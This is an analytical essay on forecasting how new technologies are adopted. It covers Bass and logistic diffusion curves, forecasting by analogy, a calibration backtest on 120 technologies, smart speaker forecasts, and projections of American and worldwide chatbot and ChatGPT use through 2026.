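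Bass and colleagues used what they called "guessing by analogy" to forecast satellite television subscriptions for 1994 to 1999. They asked managers whether subscriptions would grow more like colour television sales in the 1960s or cable subscriptions in the 1980s, and the managers chose cable. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, note that the promising results were based on only five observations. They also cite evidence that people tend to pick analogues that are recent or easy to recall, and that their first choice still influences them after they have seen better ones.

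Albers (2004), in *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch*, points out that p and q depend on each other, so a forecaster can't average them independently. Suppose one analogue has p = 0.002 and q = 0.80, and another has p = 0.03 and q = 0.26. New adoptions of both peak about 7.5 years after launch. Averaging the coefficients gives p = 0.016 and q = 0.53, which puts the peak at 6.4 years, about a year earlier than for either product. Averaging the two adoption curves instead would avoid this.

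The ceiling can be just as hard to choose. Tiwari and colleagues quote a count of 753,000 speakers in India in 2018, given as equal to 20.7% of English-speaking households with internet access. That implies about 3.6 million such households, which a forecaster in 2018 could reasonably have taken as the ceiling. But the IDC and Euromonitor figures imply sales of about 4.7 million speakers by the end of 2023, even leaving out 2019, and sales were still growing. Some households bought more than one speaker. The market had also widened, since the Echo now understands Hindi as well as English, and Euromonitor attributes growth partly to support for regional languages.

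### How much p and q vary

The averages usually quoted are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) covers 213 applications from 15 articles, some of which reused the same data. It relates the parameters to the kind of innovation, the country, the form of the model and the estimation method. A published value can therefore be a poor match for a new product if any of these differ.

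Small differences in p can shift the predicted peak in adoption by years. In a worked example for a room temperature control unit, Lilien and colleagues use p = 0.1 and q = 0.41. This q is close to the average, but the above-average p brings the peak forward from 6.2 years after launch to 2.8.

Choosing analogues from the same industry may not help much. Goodwin and colleagues compared published values of p and q for 54 American products launched between 1815 and 1991, in five groups ranging from agricultural equipment to consumer electronics. After allowing for launch date, ceiling and length of the data, they found no significant difference in either value between the groups.

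The launch date did matter in their own data on consumer electronics, where q was higher for products launched after 1995. With ten yearly observations per product, their equations give p = 0.017 and q = 0.36 for the older products, and p = 0.019 and q = 0.65 for the newer ones. For a launch in India in late 2017, the older values put the peak 8.1 years later, around the end of 2025, and the newer values put it 5.3 years later, in early 2023. The window in the Indian forecast is wide enough to include both dates.

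Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the internet may have strengthened word of mouth, but they also cite research that attributes the rise in q to rapidly falling prices. If falling prices are the cause, a forecaster would need to know whether prices in India will fall as they did in the country the analogue came from.

Forecasters can also use adoption curves from similar countries. Ilonen and colleagues (2006) estimated mobile phone use in one country by combining Bass curves from countries that resembled it. But Goodwin and colleagues point out that these were not true forecasts, because the curves covered the same years as the outcomes being estimated.

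### How accurate forecasts are before launch

Goodwin and colleagues ran one of the larger tests of forecasting by analogy, using an American trade association's sales database. Their analogues were 23 products launched before 1995, with data only up to 1995. Their targets were 21 later products, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones, with 210 yearly sales figures in total. For each target, they measured the average forecast error as a percentage of the product's mean yearly sales, so that the tiny sales of the first year or two would not dominate the result.

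| Source of p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| The target's own sales (hindsight) | 14% |
| The analogue that turned out best (hindsight) | 30% |
| All 23 analogues | 53% |
| Five most similar analogues | 53% |
| Regression on product attributes | 54% |
| Three most similar analogues | 59% |
| Most similar analogue | 65% |
| One analogue at random | 69% |
| Published averages, Jiang and colleagues | 69% |
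| Published averages, Lilien and colleagues | 103% |

The Bass curve fits these products fairly well in hindsight, with an error of 14%, but every method a forecaster could have used before launch had an error of at least 53%. Smartphones are an extreme case, with an error of only 2% for a curve fitted to their own sales and 45% for the best of the 23 analogues.

Forecasts based on the most similar product were not significantly better than those based on a random one, even though the researchers compared products on 13 attributes, including portability and how many days an average earner had to work to buy one. Averaging several products helped more, but going beyond five or six added little. The published averages probably did badly in part because they came from older products and their q was too low. Their poor performance also weakens the check in the Indian study, since agreement with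 published values is not good evidence of accuracy.

Forecasts made before launch would probably be less accurate than the table suggests, because Goodwin and colleagues gave every method a ceiling estimated from the target's later sales. However, the errors are for yearly sales, which are harder to forecast than cumulative adoption.

Company forecasts have had errors of a similar size. Goodwin and colleagues cite a 1967 study by Tull in which 16 firms' forecasts for new consumer products missed by 49% on average. They also infer an error of about 60% for products that were new to the world from a 2002 survey by Kahn.

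With errors this large, forecasters should give a range. But Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva found in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* (2014) that forecasters rarely, if ever, give a probability distribution for adoption before launch, and that even prediction intervals are uncommon in the literature. They recommend basing the forecast on a formal model and using other methods for tasks such as estimating the ceiling on adoption.

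### A smartphone or a tablet as the analogue

A forecast for American smart speakers can depend heavily on which earlier product serves as the analogue. A Bass curve with an assumed ceiling of 90% has p = 0.02 and q = 0.64 if it passes through the earlier smartphone figures of 14% after three years and 61% after six and a half. The tablet values, p = 0.14 and q = 0.60, are assumptions that illustrate a product that spreads quickly and then stalls.

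The table repeats the earlier calculation from Edison's January 2019 reading of 23%, but with the smartphone and tablet curves. The first row is the earlier result, for comparison.

| Analogue | Years from launch to peak | Share of eventual owners by January 2019 | Implied ceiling | Forecast for January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average past product | 6.2 | 25% | 91% | 75% |
| Smartphone | 5.3 | 31% | 74% | 71% |
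| Tablet | 2.0 | 80% | 29% | 29% |

Edison found 35% in 2025. The forecast based on tablets was 6 points too low, and the one based on smartphones was 36 points too high. A forecaster in 2019 could have defended using either product, because a smart speaker has a voice assistant, like a phone, but is an extra device that few people need, like a tablet.

If a survey had instead set the ceiling at 60%, the choice of earlier product would have mainly affected the timing. The smartphone curve would have given 19% ownership in January 2019 and the tablet curve 48%, but both would have reached at least 58% by January 2025. Both 2025 forecasts would have been far too high because of the ceiling.

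### Updating the forecast as data arrive

A forecaster can rely less on the analogues over time by using Bayesian updating, which starts with values estimated from the analogues and gives more weight to the product's own data as those data become more precise. Sultan and colleagues used this kind of updating to combine their meta-analysis results with new data.

For a single parameter such as q, the calculation is a weighted average. Let σ be the standard deviation of q among the analogues, and s the standard error of the estimate from the new product's own sales. If both uncertainties follow a normal distribution, then

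updated q = (1 − w) × (analogues' mean q) + w × (own estimate of q)

where w = σ² / (σ² + s²). Suppose the analogues have a mean q of 0.38 with σ = 0.15, and the product's own sales suggest 0.60. The table keeps that estimate fixed while its standard error falls.

| Standard error of own estimate | Weight on own data | Updated q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6% | 0.39 |
| 0.15 | 50% | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 90% | 0.58 |

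The same rule works for the ceiling, but the product's early data contain so little information about it that the forecast stays close to its starting point. The formula also treats the estimate from the product's own data as unbiased. The drift that Van den Bulte and Lilien found means early estimates of q are often too high, so updating would carry part of that error into the forecast.

Updating can also make a forecaster too confident. A forecaster who gave the smartphone and tablet curves equal probability in January 2019 would have an average forecast of 50% for 2025. For January 2020, the smartphone curve predicts 35% and the tablet curve 26%, and Edison found 27%. If readings vary around the correct curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, that result is about 32 times as likely under the tablet curve as under the smartphone curve. The probability of the tablet curve rises to 97%,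 and the average forecast for 2025 falls to 30%, much closer to the outcome of 35%.

A year later, the smartphone curve predicts 47% ownership and the tablet curve 27%. Edison found 33%, which is 6 points above the tablet curve but 14 below the smartphone curve, so the odds in favour of the tablet curve rise to more than 300,000 to 1. The forecaster would now be practically certain of the tablet curve, even though it never goes above 29% and ownership had already reached 33%.

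The mistake was to allow only two possible curves. Lilien and colleagues mention the hierarchical Bayesian approach as one of the more sophisticated ways to estimate the Bass model. It treats the parameters of all products as draws from a common distribution, so a new product can differ from every analogue. The width of the forecast then depends on how much products differ from each other. Two or three analogues are too few to show this, but a pool of 120 technologies might be enough.

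## A test of calibration on 120 technologies

Wagenvoort tested forecasts for 120 technologies, from medieval monasteries to modern vaccines, in another chapter of his thesis, written with Joel Dyer, François Lafond and J. Doyne Farmer. They used only the early part of each adoption curve and compared the predicted distributions with what followed. They call the forecasts "well-calibrated" and say the point forecasts are typically accurate to within a factor of two. Their own figures support a weaker claim, because early forecasts typically missed by a factor of about 2.5, and the intervals were much too narrow until the researchers widened them using the same 120 technologies.

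### How they chose the technologies

The researchers collected 1,362 time series covering 339 technologies. They cut off any final period of decline, so telegraphs and sailing ships appear only up to their peak. They then applied several filters.

| Filter | Series left | Technologies left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,362 | 339 |
| At least ten observations | 958 | 290 |
| Adoption passed 80% of the estimated ceiling | 668 | 216 |
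| At least five observations below 35% of the ceiling | 457 | 155 |
| One series per technology | 155 | 155 |
| No erratic or unsuitable series, partly by judgement | 121 | 121 |
| No near-duplicates | 120 | 120 |

Of the 120 technologies, 68 come from industry, transport and agriculture, and only 14 are household or information and communication technologies. Edison's smart speaker series would not have qualified for the test, because only its first reading, 7%, is below 35% of any plausible ceiling. The backtest is therefore indirect evidence about products with such short records.

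### An asymmetric curve with a fixed shape

Their preferred curve is the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, which has a longer history in biology. If N is the level of adoption and m the ceiling, then

growth per year = kN(1 − (N/m)^β)

Here k is the early growth rate, and β sets the shape. When β is 1, this is the logistic curve. As β approaches zero, the shape approaches the Gompertz curve. The researchers set β to 2/3 for every technology, so that growth is fastest at 46% of the ceiling, between the Gompertz curve's 37% and the logistic curve's 50%. The solution is

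N(t) = m / (1 + e^(−βk(t − t₀)))^(1/β)

where t₀ shifts the curve earlier or later.

The value 2/3 is a compromise. Estimates of β vary widely between technologies, but much of that variation is estimation error. When the researchers estimated β separately for each technology, the median was 1.28 and the mean was 11.6. The mean estimate was still 8.6 when they simulated 120 technologies that all had a β of 2/3.

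In other tests, a β of about 0.35 best reproduced the observed growth rates, and 1.28 best reproduced the full spread of estimates. The value 2/3 did best only after the researchers excluded estimates above 2.41, and a statistical test rejects it on the full spread (p = 0.0006). The claim that all technologies share one shape is therefore weakly supported. The case for using one shape in forecasts is stronger, because any β between 0.5 and 1 gave similar results and a separate β for each technology made calibration worse.

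### From early data to a range of futures

The forecasting method has four steps:

1. Describe the noise. A transformation turns the curve into a straight line, and the model adds random errors to that line:

   (1/β) · ln((m/N)^β − 1) = −k(t − t₀) + σ(ε_t + 0.8ε_(t−1))

Each ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the errors. The 0.8 carries most of one year's error into the next. On the original scale, errors are roughly proportional to adoption at first and vanish near the ceiling.
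2. Choose priors, which are probability distributions for m, k, t₀ and σ set before using the technology's data. The researchers used one rule for all technologies and checked its settings against the whole set. Their prior for the ceiling peaks at 36 times current adoption and has a long upper tail.
3. Combine the priors with the early data. A sampling algorithm draws a million sets of parameters, favouring those that fit both, and keeps every hundredth.
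4. Simulate one future path from each of the 10,000 remaining sets, with new random errors, and shift it to start from the latest observation. The predicted probability that adoption will be below a given level is the share of paths below it, and the median path is the point forecast.

A ceiling 36 times current adoption is about right for a technology at 3% of its ceiling but far too high for one at 50%. When adoption is measured as a percentage of people or households, that ceiling can also exceed 100%, so Wagenvoort recommends a bounded prior for such forecasts.

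### How far the forecasts missed

In hindsight, the Bertalanffy-Richards curve explains 93% of the variation in the 120 technologies, but forecasting them was much harder. The table shows the median factor by which forecasts made at 5% of the ceiling were too high or too low, converted from the logarithmic errors in the thesis. These forecasts were possible for the 68 technologies with at least five observations by then.

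| Actual adoption on the date scored, as a share of the ceiling | Bertalanffy-Richards | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

After the first row, every curve's typical error exceeds a factor of two. The paper's claim may come from reading a logarithmic error of 1 as 100%, when it is a factor of 2.7. Sorting the same forecasts by horizon gives only slightly better results, with a typical miss of a factor of 2.0 to 2.5 between about five and thirty years ahead.

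Forecasts improved as adoption progressed. The next table shows the typical miss, averaged over all later levels of adoption, and the median ratio of forecast to outcome for two of the curves.

| Stage when forecast | Miss, Bertalanffy-Richards | Miss, logistic | Miss, Gompertz | Median ratio, Bertalanffy-Richards | Median ratio, Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of ceiling | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
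| 10% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.07 | 0.72 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.35 | 1.13 |

The Gompertz curve had the smallest errors at every stage except the earliest. The researchers discount this result, arguing that the curve's forecasts are biased downwards and that the bias happens to offset errors from noise. Their objection is fair at 10% of the ceiling, where the typical Gompertz forecast was 28% too low. It is much weaker at 25%, where the Gompertz and Bertalanffy-Richards biases were about the same size, and it fails at 50%, where the Bertalanffy-Richards forecasts were more biased.

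Those halfway forecasts were typically 35% too high. The smart speaker forecasts of 2018 and 2019 were also too high, and were also made when ownership was around half its latest level. In the backtest, the error probably comes from the prior, under which most of a technology's growth is still to come. A prior matched to the technology's stage substantially reduced the errors of forecasts made at 5%.

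But a forecaster has to guess how close a technology is to its ceiling. The researchers could pick out the date when a technology reached 5% of its ceiling only because they knew the ceiling. In January 2018, 18% of Americans owned a smart speaker, and nobody could tell whether that was a fifth of the eventual total or half of it.

### Whether the intervals were calibrated

To check calibration, the researchers found the percentile at which each outcome fell in its predicted distribution. They summarized the results with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap at any percentile between the share of outcomes that should fall below it and the share that did. A gap of 30 points could mean that only 60% of outcomes fell below the predicted 90th percentile.

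The table gives the gap in percentage points, before and after widening.

| Stage when forecast | Bertalanffy-Richards | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of ceiling | 30 → 14 | 25 → 10 | 60 → 38 |
| 10% | 22 → 10 | 18 → 9 | 49 → 31 |
| 25% | 22 → 14 | 24 → 12 | 37 → 20 |
| 50% | 17 → 12 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 14 |

Before the predicted ranges were widened, too many outcomes fell near or above the top. A plausible reason is that the early fits underestimated growth. When adoption was at 5% of the ceiling, the typical estimate of k was about a quarter below the value from the full series.

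The widening leaves the median forecast, M, where it is and stretches the distribution around it. A simulated value y becomes

- M · (y/M)^w if y is above the median
- M · (y/M)^√w if y is below it

The researchers chose w to minimize the gap at each stage, and got 1.93 at 5% of the ceiling, 2.72 at 10%, 3.58 at 25% and 1.73 at 50%. In a new forecast, the model's own estimate of the ceiling determines which w applies.

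These adjustments are large. Suppose a forecast made at 5% of the ceiling has a median of 30 million users and an interval of 15–60 million. Widening changes the interval to 11–114 million, and using the w for 25% would make it 8–359 million. In the thesis's forecast of world solar capacity in 2050, widening changes the 90% interval from 21–187 terawatts to 13–430 terawatts.

The widened forecasts still have a calibration gap of 14 points. That is compatible with good calibration, because with 68 independent technologies even a perfectly calibrated method would show a gap of more than 16 points about one time in twenty. But the sample is too small to rule out serious overconfidence. In the worst case, the 10th and 90th percentiles would both be off by 14 points in the unfavourable direction, and an 80% interval would contain only 52% of outcomes, though the true figure is probably better.

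The thesis reports actual coverage for a related task, predicting when adoption would reach half of a technology's ceiling when the true ceiling is known. For fits that used data up to 10% of the ceiling, the 90% intervals contained the actual date 45% of the time before widening and 76% after. Coverage of the 68% intervals rose from 33% to 55%. Wagenvoort notes that he fitted the widening to forecasts with an unknown ceiling, so using it here is only an approximation. The intervals were too narrow even though knowing the ceiling removes one of the main sources of uncertainty.

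### What the researchers learned from the outcomes

A forecaster in the past could not have known that β should be 2/3 or that the noise carries over at 0.8, because both values came from complete series, including the years being forecast. The priors' settings were also checked on the full set, and w was fitted to the backtest's own errors.

They have several replies. All the technologies share the same β and noise correlation, which leaves little scope for tailoring the model to any one of them. Changing the noise correlation hardly affected the results. They also refitted w 120 times, each time leaving out a different technology and applying the fitted value to it. The gaps changed by at most half a percentage point. In data simulated from the model itself, the best w at 5% of the ceiling was 1.13, compared with 1.93 for the real technologies, so the widening corrects a real mismatch and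 doesn't simply inflate every forecast.

To test their data-cleaning choices, they restored the series they had removed at the last two filters, except one with no usable forecast period. On the resulting 154 technologies, the widened Bertalanffy-Richards forecasts had gaps of 12 to 16 points, slightly worse than the original 10 to 14. At 5% of the ceiling, the fitted w for Bertalanffy-Richards changed little, from 1.93 to 1.85, while the logistic curve's fell from 3.37 to 2.47. They distrust the logistic curve mainly because of this instability, although after widening it was slightly better calibrated at every stage but the last.

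These checks make it unlikely that a few odd technologies produced the result, but they are weaker evidence that the method would work on new ones. Leaving out one technology in 120 can hardly change an average, and β, the priors and the form of the widening stayed fixed throughout the checks. The researchers chose the square root for the lower tail, for instance, after trying five options on the same data. A stricter test would be to make all these choices using half of the technologies and score the forecasts on the other half. The wider set of 154 is also a selected sample, because every technology in it still had to pass the filters for length, early data and closeness to the ceiling.

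### Why the Bass model did poorly

The researchers also ran the Bass model with the same noise and priors. Its forecasts were much too low and very poorly calibrated, although the thesis gives no figures for the size of the errors.

They fixed q at 14 times p, so growth is fastest at 46% of the ceiling, as in their own curve. This ratio is close to the 12.7 implied by the averages for past products, but the early part of the curve is very different. The table compares how far the percentage growth rate falls as adoption rises from 5% to 20% of the ceiling, calculated from each curve's equation.

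| Curve | Fall in percentage growth rate |
|---|---|
| Logistic | 16% |
| Bertalanffy-Richards, β = 2/3 | 24% |
| Gompertz | 46% |
| Bass, q = 14p | 53% |

In the Bass model, many early adopters buy independently, so percentage growth starts very high and then drops quickly. Many of the 120 technologies instead grew at a nearly constant percentage rate early on. A curve whose growth rate drops by half will forecast too little adoption for them. The Gompertz curve has the same problem. A much larger ratio of q to p would reduce the drop, but ratios that large were outside the range allowed in the backtest.

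The prior for t₀ also suited the Bass model poorly. In the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, t₀ is a point well into the rise, and the prior tends to put it after the latest observation. In the Bass formula, t₀ is the launch date, which can't be in the future. Wagenvoort and his co-authors say they did not adjust the prior for the Bass model and draw no strong conclusion from the model's failure. The test counts against a Bass model with a fixed ratio of q to p and borrowed priors, but it doesn't show how one with its own priors and a free ratio would have done.

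### Combining curves, and looking beyond them

With errors this large and rankings that change with the stage of adoption, picking a single curve may be a mistake. In *Technological Forecasting*, Meade and Islam (1998) collected 29 models and sorted them into three classes by when growth is fastest. Using simulated data, they found it easier to identify the right class than the best model, so they combined the forecasts of several models. The combined forecasts tended to be more accurate than those of the individual models.

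The 120 technologies offer some support for combining curves. For forecasts made at 10% of the ceiling, the typical logistic forecast was 22% too high and the typical Gompertz forecast 28% too low, so an average of the two would probably have been less biased than either. But the backtest scored each curve separately, so it didn't test the average. Combining curves also can't remove errors they share, and all of them ignore prices, competitors and policy because they extrapolate from past adoption alone.

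*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* tested what such information can add, using data from Austin, Texas, with 33 quarters for fitting and five for testing. A Bass model fitted to early adoption had an average error of 47%, and of 106 new adopters a quarter. A model of households' individual decisions, which included installation costs, savings on electricity and the number of neighbours with panels, had an average error of 16%, and of 32 new adopters a quarter.

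The comparison somewhat favours the decision model, because the researchers chose among its variants using errors in those same five quarters. The benefit of household data also depended on the equation. Most variants that counted nearby adopters missed by 14% to 26%, still far better than the Bass model, but replacing the number of neighbouring adopters with its logarithm raised the error to 55%, worse than the Bass model's.

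### A product that may fail

Every curve in the backtest rises towards a ceiling above current adoption. Apart from random noise, the model assigns no probability to a lasting decline.

The data could not have shown this to be a mistake, because the sources mostly recorded successful technologies and the researchers trimmed any period of decline. RCA's videodisc player, for example, was on sale for only a few years, so it would not have had the required ten yearly observations. Wagenvoort acknowledges the bias and describes the results as conditional on a technology following an S-curve.

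A product that levels off at 10% of households has completed its S-curve and could pass the filters, so the sample contains some information about low ceilings. But it contains no products that people abandoned soon after launch. The filters also exclude technologies that are still growing fast, for which forecasts might have been too low.

Nuclear power is a test of the method on a severe slowdown. Using data up to 1974, the method gives a median forecast of about 11,000 terawatt-hours of useful energy for 2024, more than four times the actual figure of about 2,500. The actual figure was still inside the widened 95% interval, near the bottom. An interval that wide can cover a stall, but nuclear plants kept running, and a product that lost nearly all its users would fall much further below its forecast.

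The widening doesn't protect against this. It stretches the lower tail less than the upper one because few outcomes fell below the predicted range, as expected in a sample without failures.

A forecaster can add the missing risk separately. If d is the probability that the product fails, then

P(outcome below x) = d · P(below x if it fails) + (1 − d) · P(below x if it survives)

Suppose the S-curve model gives an 80% interval of 10% to 50% of households, which is perfectly calibrated for products that survive, and that failed products always end up below 10%. With a 30% chance of failure, the interval contains the outcome only 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8), and the chance of ending below 10% of households rises from 10% to 37%. Even a 10% chance of failure nearly doubles the chance of ending below 10% of households, to 19%. The chance of failure can't be estimated from the 120 technologies,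 because the researchers selected only technologies that survived.

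## Forecasts for chatbots since 2023 and what happened

A chatbot is an AI assistant that people mostly type to. The popular ones run on generative AI, software that produces text or images in response to a request. OpenAI released the first mass-market generative AI chatbot, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. The best-known forecasts of American use made since then were mostly too low, but they missed by less than the later smart speaker forecasts, which were mostly too high. Some forecasts of worldwide chatbot use were too high and others too low.

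### EMARKETER's forecasts of 2023

The research firm EMARKETER forecast 77.8 million American users of generative AI "in the two years following" ChatGPT's release, according to its *Generative AI adoption climbed faster than smartphones, tablets*. The note on the forecast's chart, reproduced in *Building Trust* (2024), defines a user as a person of any age who uses generative AI at least once a month.

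The figure was probably for 2023, although the wording suggests late 2024. EMARKETER's *The huge surge of new generative AI users will slow*, also from mid-2023, forecast that 34.0% of the population, or about 116 million people, would be users by 2025. It also forecast that use among 18- to 24-year-olds would rise from 35.7% in 2023 to around 54% in 2025, a factor of 1.5. Dividing 116 million by 1.5 gives 77 million users in 2023, but this is only a rough check because EMARKETER may have expected other age groups to grow at a different rate.

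If the 77.8 million was for 2024, it was probably too low. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) describes a survey of over 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. In August 2024, 39.4% of them had used generative AI. The economists' quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, now gives 44.6% for that quarter and 46.3% for the next. About 206 million Americans are in this age group, so these shares amount to between 81 and 95 million users. The count includes people who use the software less than monthly, but leaves out everyone under 18 or over 64. EMARKETER's 2024 edition raised the estimate for that year to 100.1 million, according to Mr Branding's *100 Million Americans to Use Generative AI by End of 2024* (2024).

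EMARKETER's forecast that 34% of Americans would be monthly users in 2025 is easier to score. Bick and colleagues found that 55.9% of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in the last quarter of 2025. That age group is about 60% of the population, so its users made up 34% of all Americans, but some were not monthly users. In the August 2024 survey, 32.7% of respondents used generative AI outside work and 25.9% had done so in the previous week, so about four-fifths of these users were weekly users, and at least that share must have been monthly users. If the monthly share was only four-fifths in late 2025, the forecast was right if 18% of children and people over 64 were also monthly users, and too low if more of them were.

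Surveys of all adults suggest that the forecast of 116 million was too low. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, or about 132 million people. In the same month, Edison Research (2026) found that 52% had used one in the past week, or about 140 million. The forecast was 12% below Pew's figure and 17% below Edison's, and neither figure includes anyone under 18. The surveys took place shortly after the forecast year ended, but growth in those few weeks would explain only a small part of the gap.

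### The revisions

By 2025, EMARKETER had barely changed its forecast for that year. MediaPost's *Stock Platform Predicts GAI Growth, Use* reports the forecast as more than 120 million users by the end of 2025 and over 160 million, or 47.4% of the population, by 2029. Bourne (2025), in *GenAI User Forecast 2025*, forecasts about 163 million users in 2029, with yearly growth slowing from 9.8% in 2026 to 5.8% in 2029. Growth of 9.8% from 120 million would give about 132 million users in 2026.

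The table scores these forecasts for American users against the two surveys of adults.

| Forecast | Users expected | Ratio on Pew | Ratio on Edison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 2023, for 2025 | 116 million | 0.88 (132 million, February 2026) | 0.83 (140 million, February 2026) |
| Made in 2025, for 2025 | 120 million | 0.91 (132 million, February 2026) | 0.86 (140 million, February 2026) |
| Made in 2025, for 2026 | 132 million | 1.00 (132 million, February 2026) | 0.75 (175.5 million, May 2026) |

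The last Edison figure comes from Edison Research's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026), which reports that weekly use rose from 52% to 65% of adults between February and May 2026. By that measure, weekly use had already passed EMARKETER's forecast for 2029. The 13-point rise is too large for sampling error, since each survey wave has about 1,000 respondents, but other data don't show a similar rise. Bick and colleagues' series rose by only 4 points between the first and second quarters of 2026, to 61.8%.

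Edison's surveys also find more weekly users than Pew finds users of any frequency, so the two cannot both be right about the same behaviour. Edison tracks named platforms, which may prompt people to remember chatbots they would otherwise forget. Other surveys are spread across the same range:

- S&P Global's *Adoption of generative AI tools is skyrocketing in the US* (2025) found that 46% of adults with internet access used a generative AI tool in 2025.
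- Edison's annual survey found in January 2026 that 57% of people aged 12 and over had used an AI assistant, according to Urban Insite's *Podcasting reaching new levels in listening*.
- The survey company EMI Research Solutions (2026) reports that 35% of American consumers had used none of the tools on its list, which implies that 65% had used at least one. It asked about the past 30 days, the closest match to EMARKETER's monthly definition, but its sample may over-represent people who spend a lot of time online.

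Pew's figure for chatbot use rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, but this is hard to read as a growth rate because the question changed. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) notes that Pew previously asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard of chatbots. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and stopped could say yes in 2024 and no in 2026, so the change in wording may have hidden some of the growth.

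The slowdown EMARKETER expected has not appeared in the most consistent series, from Bick and colleagues. Their figure rose from 51.9% to 61.8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. That is a relative increase of 19%, twice the growth EMARKETER forecast for the year. In percentage points, the figure rose about as fast as in the year before, so it gives little indication yet of where adoption will level off.

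These results test EMARKETER's judgement, not a diffusion model. EMARKETER's *Generative AI Users* (2026) lists surveys, web traffic, historical trends and demographic factors as the basis for the firm's estimates, and names no equation.

### A logistic curve through OpenAI's user counts

A diffusion model is easier to test on ChatGPT's worldwide use, because OpenAI regularly announces the number of weekly users. ChatGPT had 100 million in November 2023, over 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the first two figures in October 2025 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*).

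The latest figure, 1.2 billion weekly users, may include people who use only OpenAI's other products and not ChatGPT. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", but Rocha (2026), in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*, quotes Altman as saying at the same event that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week. 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026) puts the weekly users of OpenAI's two agent products, Codex and ChatGPT Work, at over 35 million. Even if none of them used the chatbot, removing them would lower the count by only about 3%.

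A logistic curve has three parameters, so exactly one passes through the three counts. Its ceiling is 1.42 billion, its growth rate k is 1.48 a year, and its inflection point is in August 2025. OpenAI's numbers are rounded, and small changes in how one reads them move the ceiling considerably:

| Reading changed | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|
| None | 1.42 billion |
| September 2026: 1.25 billion instead of 1.2 billion | 1.53 billion |
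| October 2025: 850 million instead of 800 million | 1.35 billion |

The curve matches the counts in between poorly. It gives 0.99 billion users in late February 2026, when, according to Search Engine Land, OpenAI announced 900 million, and 1.16 billion in early August, about when ChatGPT reached 1 billion.

The denser series has nine points. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* gives 500 million weekly users for the end of March 2025 and 700 million for August. Outlook Business' *ChatGPT Prompts Climbs to 2.5 Billion Daily Prompts* gives 300 million for December 2024. Google's *AI has transformed the tech industry* places 200 million about six months before the 500 million, or around September 2024. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* dates the first billion to August 2026.

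A least-squares fit to all nine counts has a ceiling of about 1.21 billion, barely above the last count. Van den Bulte and Lilien found that fitted ceilings often end up near the latest observation. The next table shows what the same method would have produced earlier.

| Data up to | Counts used | Fitted ceiling | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6 | About 1.5 billion | 1.3 billion |
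| February 2026 | 7 | About 1.0 billion | 1.0 billion |
| September 2026 | 9 | About 1.2 billion | |

The actual count was 1.2 billion, so the earlier forecast was about 8% too high and the later one 17% too low. A forecaster who added the February 2026 count would have cut the ceiling by a third, and ChatGPT would have passed the new ceiling within seven months.

The February forecast would also have looked more certain. Curves with ceilings from 1.1 to 2.5 billion users fit the data up to October 2025 almost equally well, and they give between 1.1 and 1.7 billion users for September 2026, a range that contains the outcome. With the February count added, the curves that fit almost equally well give about 0.95 to 1.05 billion, a much narrower range that excludes the outcome.

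With the growth rate k fixed at 1.48 a year, the logistic equation gives the ceiling implied by each period of growth. ChatGPT gained about 100 million users between late February and early August 2026, which implies a ceiling of 1.1 billion. It then gained 200 million in about seven weeks, which implies 11 billion, more than the world's population. Rounding exaggerates the contrast, but no single logistic curve can slow down that much and then speed up again.

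### Recent growth rates and other worldwide forecasts

People outside OpenAI also noticed the slowdown. *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, estimated that worldwide sessions on the five largest chatbots had been flat since July 2025. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* attributed ChatGPT's slower growth that autumn to competition and a backlash against the new GPT-5 model.

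Growth rates quoted by OpenAI have been poor predictors of growth in the following months. Altman told employees in early 2026 that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. At 10%, 900 million users in late February would have become more than 1.4 billion by the end of July, but actual growth was about 2% a month.

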